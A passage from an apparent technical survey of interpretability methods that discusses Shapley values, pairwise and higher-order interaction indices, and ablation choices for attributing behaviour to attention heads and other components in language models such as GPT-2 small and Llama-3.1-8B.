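We can also derive the formula without the axiom. If we require that a component's share depend only on its own marginal contributions, the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies efficiency and symmetry. For a measure of credit, this requirement is easier to accept than the axiom. It rules out the equal split, under which a component's share depends on how many other components contribute.

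Neither reply answers Kumar and colleagues' deeper complaint. Shapley values are easy to interpret when the model is additive, but then we hardly need them, because removal effects already add up.

### Cost

Sampling takes far fewer runs than evaluating every coalition, but it is still slow. One random order takes one run per component, about as many as measuring every removal effect once. Measuring those effects for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B took 97 minutes in the comparison with JuntaLearner, so a thousand random orders without truncation would take about 67 days on the same hardware.

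Truncation and the selection step would make this much shorter, and Ghorbani and Zou report that their full method takes about as much computation as neuron conductance. COAR needed between 50,000 and 200,000 ablations depending on the network, though Shah and colleagues found that it still beat the other methods with two to five times fewer. Researchers can also reduce the number of players by treating groups of heads as single components, but this changes the shares, as in the backup example.

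### What the average hides

Splitting the average by position shows what goes into it:

| | Restored first | Restored second | Restored third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.617 |
| P | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.267 |
| B | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.117 |

The first column is the restoration effect and the third is the removal effect. U is indispensable but has no effect by itself, and B matters only when P is missing. Neither fact is visible in the last column. Reporting the first three columns keeps most of that information and takes little extra work, since sampling random orders produces it anyway.

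Kumar and colleagues make a related point about beetles. A certain temperature makes a beetle's wings grow long if the beetle has either of two mutations. People asked to explain the long wings prefer the temperature, which is necessary, to either mutation, which isn't. The case has the same structure as U with two interchangeable writers. The Shapley value would give the temperature two thirds of the credit and each mutation one sixth. This ranks the temperature first but presents a necessary condition as a partial contribution.

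Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts define a two-player game between the 26 heads in the circuit and the other 118. Relative to ablating both groups, all the heads together score 3.68 logits, the circuit alone 2.24, and the other heads alone −1.07. The Shapley value gives the circuit about 95% of the total and the other heads about 5%, or 0.19 logits. This is a more sensible division than the 129% that the circuit gets from its removal effect. But the 0.19 averages a gain of 1.44 when the circuit is intact and a loss of 1.07 when it is ablated, and 118 heads that always added 0.19 would get the same share.

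## Can interactions be reported instead of divided up?

In the two-player game between GPT-2 small's IOI circuit and the model's other heads, the Shapley value split the interaction of 2.52 logits equally between the players. We could instead report the interaction as a third number, next to what each player adds alone.

With two players, reporting interactions gives a complete account. The 144 separate heads have 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so researchers usually stop at pairs and must then decide what to do with effects that need three or more heads at once. This section uses the sign convention for adding components back, so interactions are positive when parts need each other and negative when parts can replace each other.

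### Three ways to score a pair

Take a pair of components, i and j, and a context C, meaning the set of other components that are intact. In that context the pair's interaction is

Δ(i, j | C) = v(C, i, j) − v(C, i) − v(C, j) + v(C)

and it usually changes with C. Three indices turn these many values into one score per pair.

The oldest of these indices, the Shapley interaction index, treats the pair i and j as a single player, puts all players in a random order, and averages the pair's interaction over the sets of components that come before it. This average equals the change in i's Shapley value when j is always intact rather than always ablated. The Shapley values of the single components already add up to the whole behaviour, so the pair scores are additional to that total.

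*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposes scores for single components and pairs that together add up to the total. A component's score is its effect with everything else ablated. A pair's score is the interaction between its members when the only other components left intact are those that come before both in a given order, averaged over all orders.

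In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) use regression to score individual components and pairs of components. They choose the scores so that the total for each coalition, counting its members and the pairs inside it, is as close as possible to the coalition's worth. For the full set, the total must equal the worth exactly.

The three-head example from the previous section shows how the indices differ. U is the upstream head, P is the main writer, and B is P's weaker backup.

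| | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.617 | 0 | 0.117 |
| P | 0.267 | 0 | 0.117 |
| B | 0.117 | 0 | 0.117 |
| U and P | 0.65 | 0.767 | 0.65 |
| U and B | 0.35 | 0.467 | 0.35 |
| P and B | −0.35 | −0.233 | −0.35 |
| Sum | 1.65 | 1 | 1 |

In every column, the pair scores show that both writers depend on U and that P and B can replace each other, which the single scores do not show. None of the columns contains the amounts we used to build the example, which were 1 for U and P, 0.7 for U and B, and −0.7 for all three heads together. A list of pairs has no row for the −0.7, so each index divides it among the rows that exist. For a three-way effect of 1, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair ½ and each component ⅓. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair ⅓ and each component 0. Faith-Shap gives each pair ½ and subtracts ⅙ from each component's score.

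Tsai and colleagues use a task for 11 people to show how the Shapley-Taylor rule can mislead. A person working alone earns nothing. A larger group earns 1 unit per member, minus 0.1 for every pair in it because some people don't cooperate, so all 11 together earn 5.5. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, the amount they earn alone, and splits the 5.5 among the 55 pairs. Each pair gets +0.1, even though it lowers the group's earnings by 0.1. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091. Like these people, many attention heads do nothing on their own, when every other head is ablated.

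### A three-way effect seen through pairs

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, test pair scores on three-way XOR, a function with no pairwise effect. A model receives three random bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Ablating a bit means replacing it with a coin flip. If even one bit is ablated, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other two are, so its average is ½. The average moves to the right answer only when all three bits are intact, so the whole effect, +½ or −½ depending on the bits, belongs to the triple.

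Aghilar and colleagues report that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of 0, which hides the effect. The Shapley interaction index and two related indices give every pair a score of +¼ or −¼, which wrongly suggests a pairwise effect.

Both indices require the analyst to choose the largest group size to score, and the zeros depend on that choice. If the size is three, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give the pairs 0 and the triple the full ±½. If the analyst stops at pairs, the published formulas give each pair ±⅙ under Shapley-Taylor and ±¼ under Faith-Shap. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the largest groups in their index, Shapley-Taylor, absorb all higher-order effects. So with either index, a report that stops at pairs spreads the triple's effect over them. Including triples gets this case right, but the report then has nearly half a million entries for GPT-2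 small.

Aghilar and colleagues also trained small networks on the XOR task and report that their scores recover 320 to 412 times as much interaction as the pair indices. This doesn't fit their theorem, which gives a synergy of ½ and a pair score of ¼, a ratio of 2. The mismatch may have occurred because positive and negative pair scores cancelled when averaged over inputs.

Their broader argument doesn't depend on these ratios. A pair score is a single signed number, so we can't tell from a score near 0 whether two components don't interact, interact only through a third, or help each other in some contexts and replace each other in others.

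### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar and colleagues propose three numbers per component. They measure a component's gain, which is how much the loss falls when we add the component to a context, and pick out three gains: the smallest over all contexts, the largest, and the gain when no other component is intact. Then

unique = smallest gain

redundant = gain alone − smallest gain

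synergistic = largest gain − gain alone

The three parts add up to the largest gain, so the method splits what a component contributes in its best case. If the gain is smaller when other components are present, those components presumably do the same work, and if it is larger, the component depends on them.

| Component | Gain alone | Smallest | Largest | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
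| Always adds 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of two, either suffices | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One of two, both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One bit of three-way XOR | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Backup B in the three-head example | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The first three rows are what we would want. The XOR row correctly shows pure synergy, but a bit in a two-way XOR gets the same three numbers, so the split doesn't tell us how many components take part. The last row is wrong for our purposes because it gives B no redundancy, even though B is a backup and P can do all of its work. A component can have redundancy only if it has an effect alone, and B has no effect without U. Most late heads in a circuit depend on earlier ones in the same way.

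Aghilar and colleagues define a pair's synergy as its most positive interaction over all contexts and its redundancy as the size of its most negative one, so a pair can have both. In the three-way XOR, every pair gets a synergy of ½, so this method also represents a three-way effect as three pairwise ones.

### Ten heads, 1,024 coalitions

Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to ten heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small: the three main name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token groups. They ran all 1,024 coalitions of these heads, which took about 21 minutes on one processor. They replaced ablated heads' outputs with averages and measured the logit difference on 30 prompts, then repeated this for a total of five samples of prompts. The other 134 heads presumably ran as normal.

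When name mover 9.6 is the only one of the ten heads kept, it raises the logit difference by 0.15. Its best gain is 0.19 and its worst is −1.21, so in at least one context the model does much better without it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that ablating this head in the intact model improved performance. The formulas give the head a unique part of −1.21, a redundant part of 1.37 and a synergistic part of 0.04. A redundancy of 1.37 is odd for a head that never contributes more than 0.19. It is this large because the redundant part measures the whole fall from the gain alone to the worst gain, including any harm the head does.

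Aghilar and colleagues define a head's gain alone as what it adds when the other nine heads are ablated. They equate this with the usual score from patching one head at a time, and conclude that heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 are nearly invisible to patching because their gains alone are −0.05, −0.24 and −0.02. But removing a head from the intact model is a different measurement, made in another of the head's 512 contexts. The gain alone also differs from the restoration effect, which was larger for 9.9 than for any other head. When the other nine heads are ablated, a head receives damaged input, and without the S-inhibition heads nothing steers 9.9 towards the right name.

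The pair results fit the known circuit better. Aghilar and colleagues later repeated the analysis with 26 heads, and the table gives the average synergy and redundancy from both runs.

| Heads paired | Synergy (10 heads) | Redundancy (10 heads) | Synergy (26 heads) | Redundancy (26 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction with S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token with S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
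| Duplicate-token with induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Name movers with each other | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| S-inhibition with each other | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |

Induction heads supply the signal that S-inhibition heads act on, so we expect synergy between them, and both runs show it clearly. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name in different ways, so we expect redundancy. The ten-head run has only one such pair, heads 3.0 and 5.5, and it shows redundancy. In the 26-head run, which has 12 such pairs, synergy is nearly as large as redundancy.

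In the ten-head results, name movers have more synergy with each other (0.272) than redundancy (0.165), and the gap is wider for the S-inhibition heads. This contradicts Aghilar and colleagues' prediction that heads in the same group would be mainly redundant, although they write that the results confirm it. The 26-head run reverses both comparisons, but only slightly, and it counts head 10.10 as a fourth name mover. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether name movers mostly help or mostly replace one another by this measure.

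The larger run also shows that the redundancy score does not distinguish duplication from opposition. The two heads with the largest redundant parts, 10.7 (3.07) and 11.10 (2.70), are the negative name movers. In their worst contexts they reduce the logit difference by 2.02 and 1.53, respectively. Alone, each increases it by more than 1, presumably because it then suppresses the wrong name. Nothing in the circuit duplicates their work, so their high scores come from opposition.

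### How extremes behave

If we sample coalitions instead of trying them all, we may miss the ones that give the minimum or maximum. Any resulting error makes the estimated unique part too high and the estimated synergistic part too low. Aghilar and colleagues point out the first error and conclude that a negative unique part from a sample is trustworthy, while a positive one may disappear with more sampling.

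Measurement noise has the opposite effect. Suppose a head has a gain of 0 in all 512 contexts, and we measure each gain with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 0.1. The largest measured gain will be about 0.3 and the smallest about −0.3, so a head that does nothing would appear to have both synergy and redundancy. Noise wasn't a serious problem in the ten-head run, where most values varied by 0.03 or less between samples of prompts. It would matter more in a run with millions of coalitions and few prompts for each.

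Extremes also grow with the number of players. Every context in the ten-head run is a possible context in the 26-head run, with the 16 additional heads left intact. If the prompts are comparable, a complete search over 26 heads therefore cannot narrow any head's range. Of the 20 minima and maxima for the original ten heads, 19 moved outward. The synergistic part of induction head 5.5 rose from 1.14 to 3.02, although the network had not changed. The exception is the minimum for head 9.6, which moved inward from −1.21 to −1.06. There are too many coalitions of 26 heads to run them all, so the larger run presumably sampled them and missed the worst one for this head.

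For these reasons the three parts aren't shares. The ten heads' largest gains add up to 9.4 logits, on a task where GPT-2 small's whole logit difference is about 3.6. An average such as the Shapley value depends a little on every coalition, whereas an extreme depends on a single coalition, which may be one of the least natural states of the network. The extreme can still help show whether a component could ever matter, since a maximum of 0 over a complete search rules out that possibility within the set we searched.

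### Looking only for the large interactions

A complete search is impossible for more than a few dozen components, so another group of methods assumes that most interactions are negligible and tries to find the rest. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the value of a coalition S as

v(S) = sum over all sets T of F(T) × (−1)^(number of components in both S and T)

This is a Fourier transform for functions of on-off switches, with one coefficient F(T) for every set T of components. For a pair, the coefficient is a quarter of the pair's interaction averaged over all coalitions of the other components. The method assumes sparsity, which means that nearly all coefficients are close to 0, and low degree, which means that the large ones belong to small sets, usually of fewer than five members.

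SPEX uses ablations that divide the coefficients into 256 groups and give the sum of each group. Few coefficients are large, so most groups contain at most one of these. Repeating the experiment with certain components switched between ablated and intact either flips that coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which components are in its set. The pattern of signs identifies the set, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy line. SPEX needs about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) runs for n components. For 100 components, that is over 20,000 runs, compared with 79 million sets of five or fewer components.

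Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to the words and sentences of a prompt, not to parts of a network. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold with *ProxySPEX* and also tested it on attention heads. They add a third assumption, hierarchy, which says that if a set has a large coefficient, so do the smaller sets within it. They ablate random subsets, fit an ensemble of decision trees to the results, and read the coefficients off the trees. Such trees find hierarchical interactions easily, and about 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce the full fit. Shapley values and all three pair indices can be calculated from the coefficients by formula, so an analyst who has the interactions can still divide them up later.

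Butler and colleagues tested the hierarchy assumption on words and image patches. When a set was important, on average more than 80% of its subsets with one fewer member were important too. They didn't test it on heads, but there is reason to expect it to hold there. If either of two components A and B suffices, or if both are needed, the Fourier coefficients of A, B and the pair are all the same size. In the three-way XOR, each bit, each pair and the triple also have Fourier coefficients of equal size, although the expansion we used earlier assigns the effect only to the triple. So whether an effect counts as three-way depends partly on the expansion we use. Hierarchy fails when a set has a coefficient but its subsets don't, and the trees did badly in simulations of this case. In a network, performance would have to flip up and down each time we ablated another member of the set, which seems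 unlikely for a circuit.

### Interactions among heads in Llama

For the experiment on heads, Butler and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 231 multiple-choice questions on US history. They studied three layers at a time, which gives 96 heads, and left the rest of the model intact. They defined the worth of a coalition of heads as the model's accuracy on 120 of the questions, and measured it for 5,000 random coalitions. This took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They used the other 111 questions for testing.

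They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to delete, keeping 50%, 66% or 83% of the 96. At every level, and in the early, middle and late layers, ProxySPEX's choices gave higher test accuracy than those of a linear model fitted to the same ablations and the best of 5,000 random choices. The gains on Butler and colleagues' conference poster range from 1% to 11%, with the largest in the first three layers. The test had 111 questions, so each accounts for 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, and the smallest gains may amount to one or two questions. The result supports the claim that interactions help to predict which heads the model can lose, but the experiment doesn't test whether any particular interaction is real.

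The poster also shows how much of the fitted function comes from single heads and how much from interactions, measured by the sum of squared coefficients:

| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

These percentages understate how much the heads depend on each other. If a model had two perfectly interchangeable components, removing either one alone would have no effect. Yet the single components would together score 67% and the interaction 33%, because all three coefficients are equal in size. By that standard, the late layers are highly interactive.

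Part of the interaction within layers comes from the experiment itself. After zeroing some of a layer's 32 heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining heads' outputs to compensate, doubling them if half were gone. This makes each head's contribution depend on how many other heads in the layer are missing, which is an interaction. They applied the same scaling at every depth, so it doesn't explain why the interactions grow in later layers. Measuring accuracy also creates interactions, because a question flips from right to wrong only when the damage passes a threshold. And because a random subset removes about half of the 96 heads, the coefficients describe layers that are already badly damaged.

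An interaction score depends on how we assign values to coalitions, and some published scores use a value that, unlike accuracy, doesn't measure what the model does. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) reports redundancy among triples of heads and is the source of the TinyLlama head scores in the previous section. The paper defines a coalition's value as the entropy of the positions its heads attend to most, which measures how varied their attention patterns are across inputs. A pair's score is then the mutual information between the two heads' patterns, which can't be negative whatever the heads do to the output. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair scored 6.215, the natural logarithm of the number of examples, 500. Any two heads would get that score if neither head's pattern repeated across the examples, even if the heads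 were unrelated.

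## Can a different choice of parts or ablation make effects add?

Shapley values and interaction scores handle effects that don't add up without changing the network or how it is divided into components. Researchers have also tried to make the effects add up by holding some of the network's responses fixed, dividing the network into different parts, retraining it without normalisation, or replacing ablated outputs with better-chosen values. Some of these changes remove interactions only from the measurement, and the components still interact.

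### Freezing the parts that respond

Interactions arise where later computation is nonlinear, as the curvature formula showed. In a transformer, these nonlinearities are in the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the MLP neurons. Direct logit attribution freezes only the last normalisation scale. If we freeze all the attention weights and scales and replace the MLPs with something simpler, contributions add up by construction.

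Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their attribution graphs explain one output on one prompt:

1. They train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features, which are units that are rarely active and often respond to a recognisable concept. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
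2. They run the original model on the prompt and fix the attention weights and normalisation scales at the values from that run.
3. They add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the substitute matches the model's activations and output exactly on this prompt.
4. They draw an edge from each active feature to each later one it affects. The edge's value is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight, which sums over all the linear paths between the two.

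The input to a feature is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

Freezing parts of the network removes the interactions, but it also removes those parts' responses to an ablation. In the earlier example of a head that splits its attention between two names, two components together gave the right name a weight of 0.98. If we freeze the weight at that value, ablating either component or both doesn't change it. The effects then add because they are all zero, and the two components get no credit for steering the head. The S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit work mainly by steering other heads in this way.

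Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show what information attention moves between positions but not why it moves. In one example, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they suggest it matters mainly through the attention patterns.

Some interactions remain in the frozen graph because a feature is active only when its input exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and two edges each supply 2. The feature's activation is 4, and each edge gets credit for half of it, but removing either one lowers the activation to 0. The graph also contains only features active on the prompt, so it leaves out dormant backups.

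A substitute that matches the model on one prompt may still work differently internally. On prompts where an 18-layer test model was right but less than 80% confident, the largest transcoder for that model gave the same next token only 50% of the time without the error terms and the freezing. Error terms have no incoming edges, so the graph can't trace credit back past them. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in the original model, the results generally agreed with the graphs in direction and pattern, with some deviations.

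### One linear graph without a substitute

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, also freeze the model's nonlinear responses, but without a trained substitute. They treat attention heads and MLP layers as lookups. Each one scores a set of entries (token positions for a head, neurons for an MLP layer), converts the scores into weights, and sums the entries' values using those weights. With the weights fixed at their values from the original run, each component's output is a plain sum.

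Chen and colleagues' algorithm, UNPACK, starts from an output logit and works backwards. It divides a component's credit among its entries, then divides each entry's credit among the earlier components that produced it. At an attention head, a third of the credit goes to the query, a third to the key and a third to the value. Components that affect where the head attends therefore receive credit, which they don't in Anthropic's graphs. The equal split is a convention, though Chen and colleagues report that their results were stable in the variants they tried.

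Proportional division gives extreme shares when contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 3 and −2.5 to a score, their shares of the credit are 3/0.5 = 6 and −2.5/0.5 = −5. UNPACK avoids such extremes by never dividing by less than 80% of the contributions' combined size. Here that minimum is 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4, so the shares become 0.68 and −0.57. They sum to 0.11 instead of 1, so 89% of the credit is lost at that step. Erasure and copy suppression produce this kind of cancellation, so the credits add up least well where components oppose each other.

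Chen and colleagues checked their scores against ablations in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed one component's signal from the input of all later attention heads or all later MLP layers, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the scores had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the damage. However, they tested only about five components per layer, chosen to have widely spread scores, which makes the ranking easier. Because they removed one component at a time, they didn't test whether the scores predict joint effects.

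A component can also make a large contribution without being necessary for the task. In GPT-2 small, components in layer 0 received high credit on IOI prompts and equally high credit on control prompts in which no name repeats. Heads in the circuit lost credit on the controls, and those in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources of the relevant connections 30 to 70 percentage points less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that the layer-0 components act as a constant offset. They needed matched prompts without the task to find this, and they had none for the Greater-Than task.

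Both graphs assign credit for what happened in a single run. They remove interactions from the calculation but not from the network, so we can't predict the effect of ablating two components by adding their credits.

### Parts that can be ablated together

Attention heads and neurons are the units that a model's designers chose, and other units might interact less. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for such units in the weights. They split each weight matrix into a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains the subcomponents to meet four conditions:

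- They add up to the original weights, with a remainder term that takes up any difference.
- The model needs as few of them as possible at each token.
- Ablating the unneeded ones, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each one is as simple as possible, which the training encourages by penalising subcomponents that are needed often.

A second neural network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number g from 0 to 1. During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact and one with g = 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. The training penalises the difference between the masked model's output distribution and the original's. There are too many combinations of multipliers to try them all, so VPD also runs an adversarial search for the ones that change the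 output most.

VPD requires that ablating any combination of the unneeded parts be harmless, which is stricter than requiring only that ablating all of them at once be harmless. Suppose A adds 1 to a logit and B subtracts 1. Ablating both changes nothing, so the weaker test could classify both as unneeded. VPD must count both as needed, because ablating either one alone changes the output.

In our earlier notation, the third condition makes D(R) zero for every set R of unneeded subcomponents, so every interaction among them is zero. It does not constrain sets that contain a needed subcomponent. If P writes the answer and B is a perfect backup, training can mark P as needed and B as unneeded, or the reverse, because ablating either one alone does no harm. In both cases the interaction between P and B remains, and one of them gets all the importance.

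Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. The loss rose from 2.71 in the original model to 2.84 under random masks, and to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, when only the needed subcomponents remained.

The adversarial search shows that the supposedly unneeded subcomponents still interact. The KL divergence between the ablated model's output and the original's (0 would mean identical distributions) was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. A uniform distribution over the vocabulary would score at most about 10.8, so ablating some combinations of these subcomponents makes the model confidently wrong.

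Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that researchers are likely to perform, rather than complete robustness. An adversary can exploit small amounts of random interference from many unused parts, and a decomposition that ruled this out might have to reject simple descriptions that are nearly right. They think much more robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much is enough.

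### Should unrelated parts interact?

Bushnaq and colleagues also give a reason to expect few interactions between the right parts. Suppose the same MLP layer looks up which city the Eiffel Tower is in and does arithmetic on the months of the year. If the two circuits changed each other's results, the model would make mistakes, so training should keep them from interacting. The argument applies only to unrelated circuits, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect related subcomponents to interact, along with a few that are active nearly all the time. A main component and its backup do the same job, so the argument gives no reason to expect them to be independent.

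They tested this roughly by scoring pairs of subcomponents that feed the same MLP layer. The score multiplies how strongly the two connect to the same neurons by how often both are important and strongly active at the same token. In the first MLP layer, most pairs scored far below 1, which is the score a subcomponent gets with itself. Many of the high scores were between subcomponents that a clustering method had already grouped into one larger part, or involved a few subcomponents that overlapped with almost everything. The second layer had many more high scores, which may mean that its decomposition went wrong.

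Overlap is necessary for interaction but doesn't guarantee it. Two subcomponents that feed the same neuron get a high overlap score even if the neuron responds linearly over the relevant range, in which case their effects add up. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the scores also leave out the effect on the model's output. The scores compare only parts within one weight matrix, so they can't detect self-repair across layers.

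VPD leaves the network unchanged and looks for boundaries that few interactions cross. The ablated model is a real network with the same architecture, and all its parts can respond, so any gain in additivity is not just an artefact of freezing. But VPD has so far succeeded only partly, in one small model, and it does not limit interactions among the 205 subcomponents in use.

### Language models without normalisation

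Researchers have removed one source of interactions from the network itself, the variable scale in each normalisation step (LayerNorm). They replaced it with a constant average while fine-tuning the four GPT-2 models for 300 to 800 steps, using at most about 1% of the original amount of training data. The resulting loss was 2.88 in GPT-2 small and 2.40 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 2.81 and 2.38 in controls that had the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm.

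With a constant scale, direct logit attribution gives the true direct effect. Rescaling can't repair any damage, because σ/σ′ is always 1. Neurons that affect the model's confidence only through the scale lose that effect, and ablating them in these models hardly changes the loss.

Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate of removal effects, more accurate, although the researchers had expected it to. They compared the estimate with real patching on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, with and without LayerNorm. A gradient estimate is exact if everything after the component is linear, so most of the error must come from attention and the MLPs. This agrees with Gong and colleagues' control, where freezing the normalisation scales left most of the backup heads' response intact.

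Of these attempts, only removing LayerNorm takes interactions out of the network, and it seems to remove a small part of them. It also changes the network we wanted to explain. In GPT-2 medium, the rate at which heads concentrate their attention on the first token fell from about 55% to 45%. Tracr models have almost no interactions, but they aren't trained.

### Choosing what to insert

Some interactions come from the ablation itself. Replacing a component's output removes the information it carried, but may also mislead later components. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls these effects deletion and spoofing. Resample ablation can spoof by inserting the output for a different name, so that the model behaves as if it had read that name. Zero ablation can spoof by putting the network in a state it never reached in training, or by injecting a reversed signal,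 as we saw with the dose scale.

In "Optimal Ablation for Interpretability", Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should be the damage done by deletion alone. To estimate it, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average over the task's prompts. This constant has no formula, so they start from the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent. They measure damage as the difference between the ablated model's predictions and the original's.

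Optimal ablation inserts the value that does the least damage, so no other ablation that ignores the input can do less. Resample ablation, for example, inserts a randomly chosen value, so its expected damage is an average over the possible values, which can't be lower than the smallest damage among them. These other ablations give the model no more information about the prompt than optimal ablation does, so Li and Janson attribute all the additional damage to spoofing.

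They compared the methods for every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They also included counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching sentence with different names. This method is less prone to spoofing because most of the sentence stays the same.

| Ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
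|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zero ablation does nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, and mean ablation does three times as much. The choice of ablation affects how components rank as well as the size of their scores. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits need more components to perform well when everything outside them is set to zero.

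The choice of ablation also affects how complete a circuit looks. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits with 1,000 connections between components and ablated everything else. The remaining error was 32% lower with optimal ablation than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. They conclude that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than earlier methods suggested. But a constant can carry information about the task even if it carries none about the prompt. If every prompt had the same answer, ablating components by replacing them with a constant that produced this answer would do no harm.

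Optimal ablation doesn't make effects add up. Suppose two components each write +1 or −1 to the output, always agree, and don't influence each other. The best constant to replace each with is 0. If we measure damage as the squared change in the output, ablating one component does 1 unit of damage and ablating both does 2² = 4, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate damages. This interaction comes entirely from the measure of damage. This kind of measure counts any change as damage, so it also gives positive scores to both a name mover and a negative name mover.

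The best constant for a component also depends on what else we ablate. Li and Janson therefore fit the constants together with the circuit, which avoids refitting them for every candidate circuit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, saves compute by fitting each component's constant with only that component ablated and reusing it throughout the search. These constants may again give later components misleading inputs when other components are ablated too. Better constants can remove interactions that the ablation caused, but not those within the network.

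### Do the conclusions survive a change of ablation?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether findings about whole circuits depend on the ablation. They studied six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They built circuits once with attention heads and MLP layers as units, and once with single MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consists of the units selected in at least half of the examples.

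They then ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks, which gives 36 measurements per model and 180 in total. With heads and MLP layers as units, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.90 to 0.97, depending on the attribution method and on how often a unit had to recur. With neurons as units, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.98.

This doesn't conflict with the ninefold difference that Li and Janson found. Differences in scale don't affect a correlation, and these ablations remove tens of heads and layers at once, or hundreds to thousands of neurons. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so two ablations give the same accuracy whenever both reduce it to zero. The result supports comparing whole circuits under either method, but it doesn't show that the two methods would give a single head the same score, or that either would make the scores add up.

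Li and Subramani measured two properties of each circuit. Necessity is the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit, minus the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of the same size and type, as a fraction of the original accuracy. The specificity gap is how much more a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's circuit, in percentage points. JuntaLearner's specificity score instead compares the damage that one circuit does to different tasks. The table shows averages over the tasks and models for two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP:

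| Units and method | Necessity (zero) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (zero) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The attribution method mattered far more than the ablation. RelP treats attention patterns and normalisation scales as constants when it calculates scores, as the frozen graphs do. EAP-IG averages ordinary gradients over several points between two prompts. With heads and MLP layers as units, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined members, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

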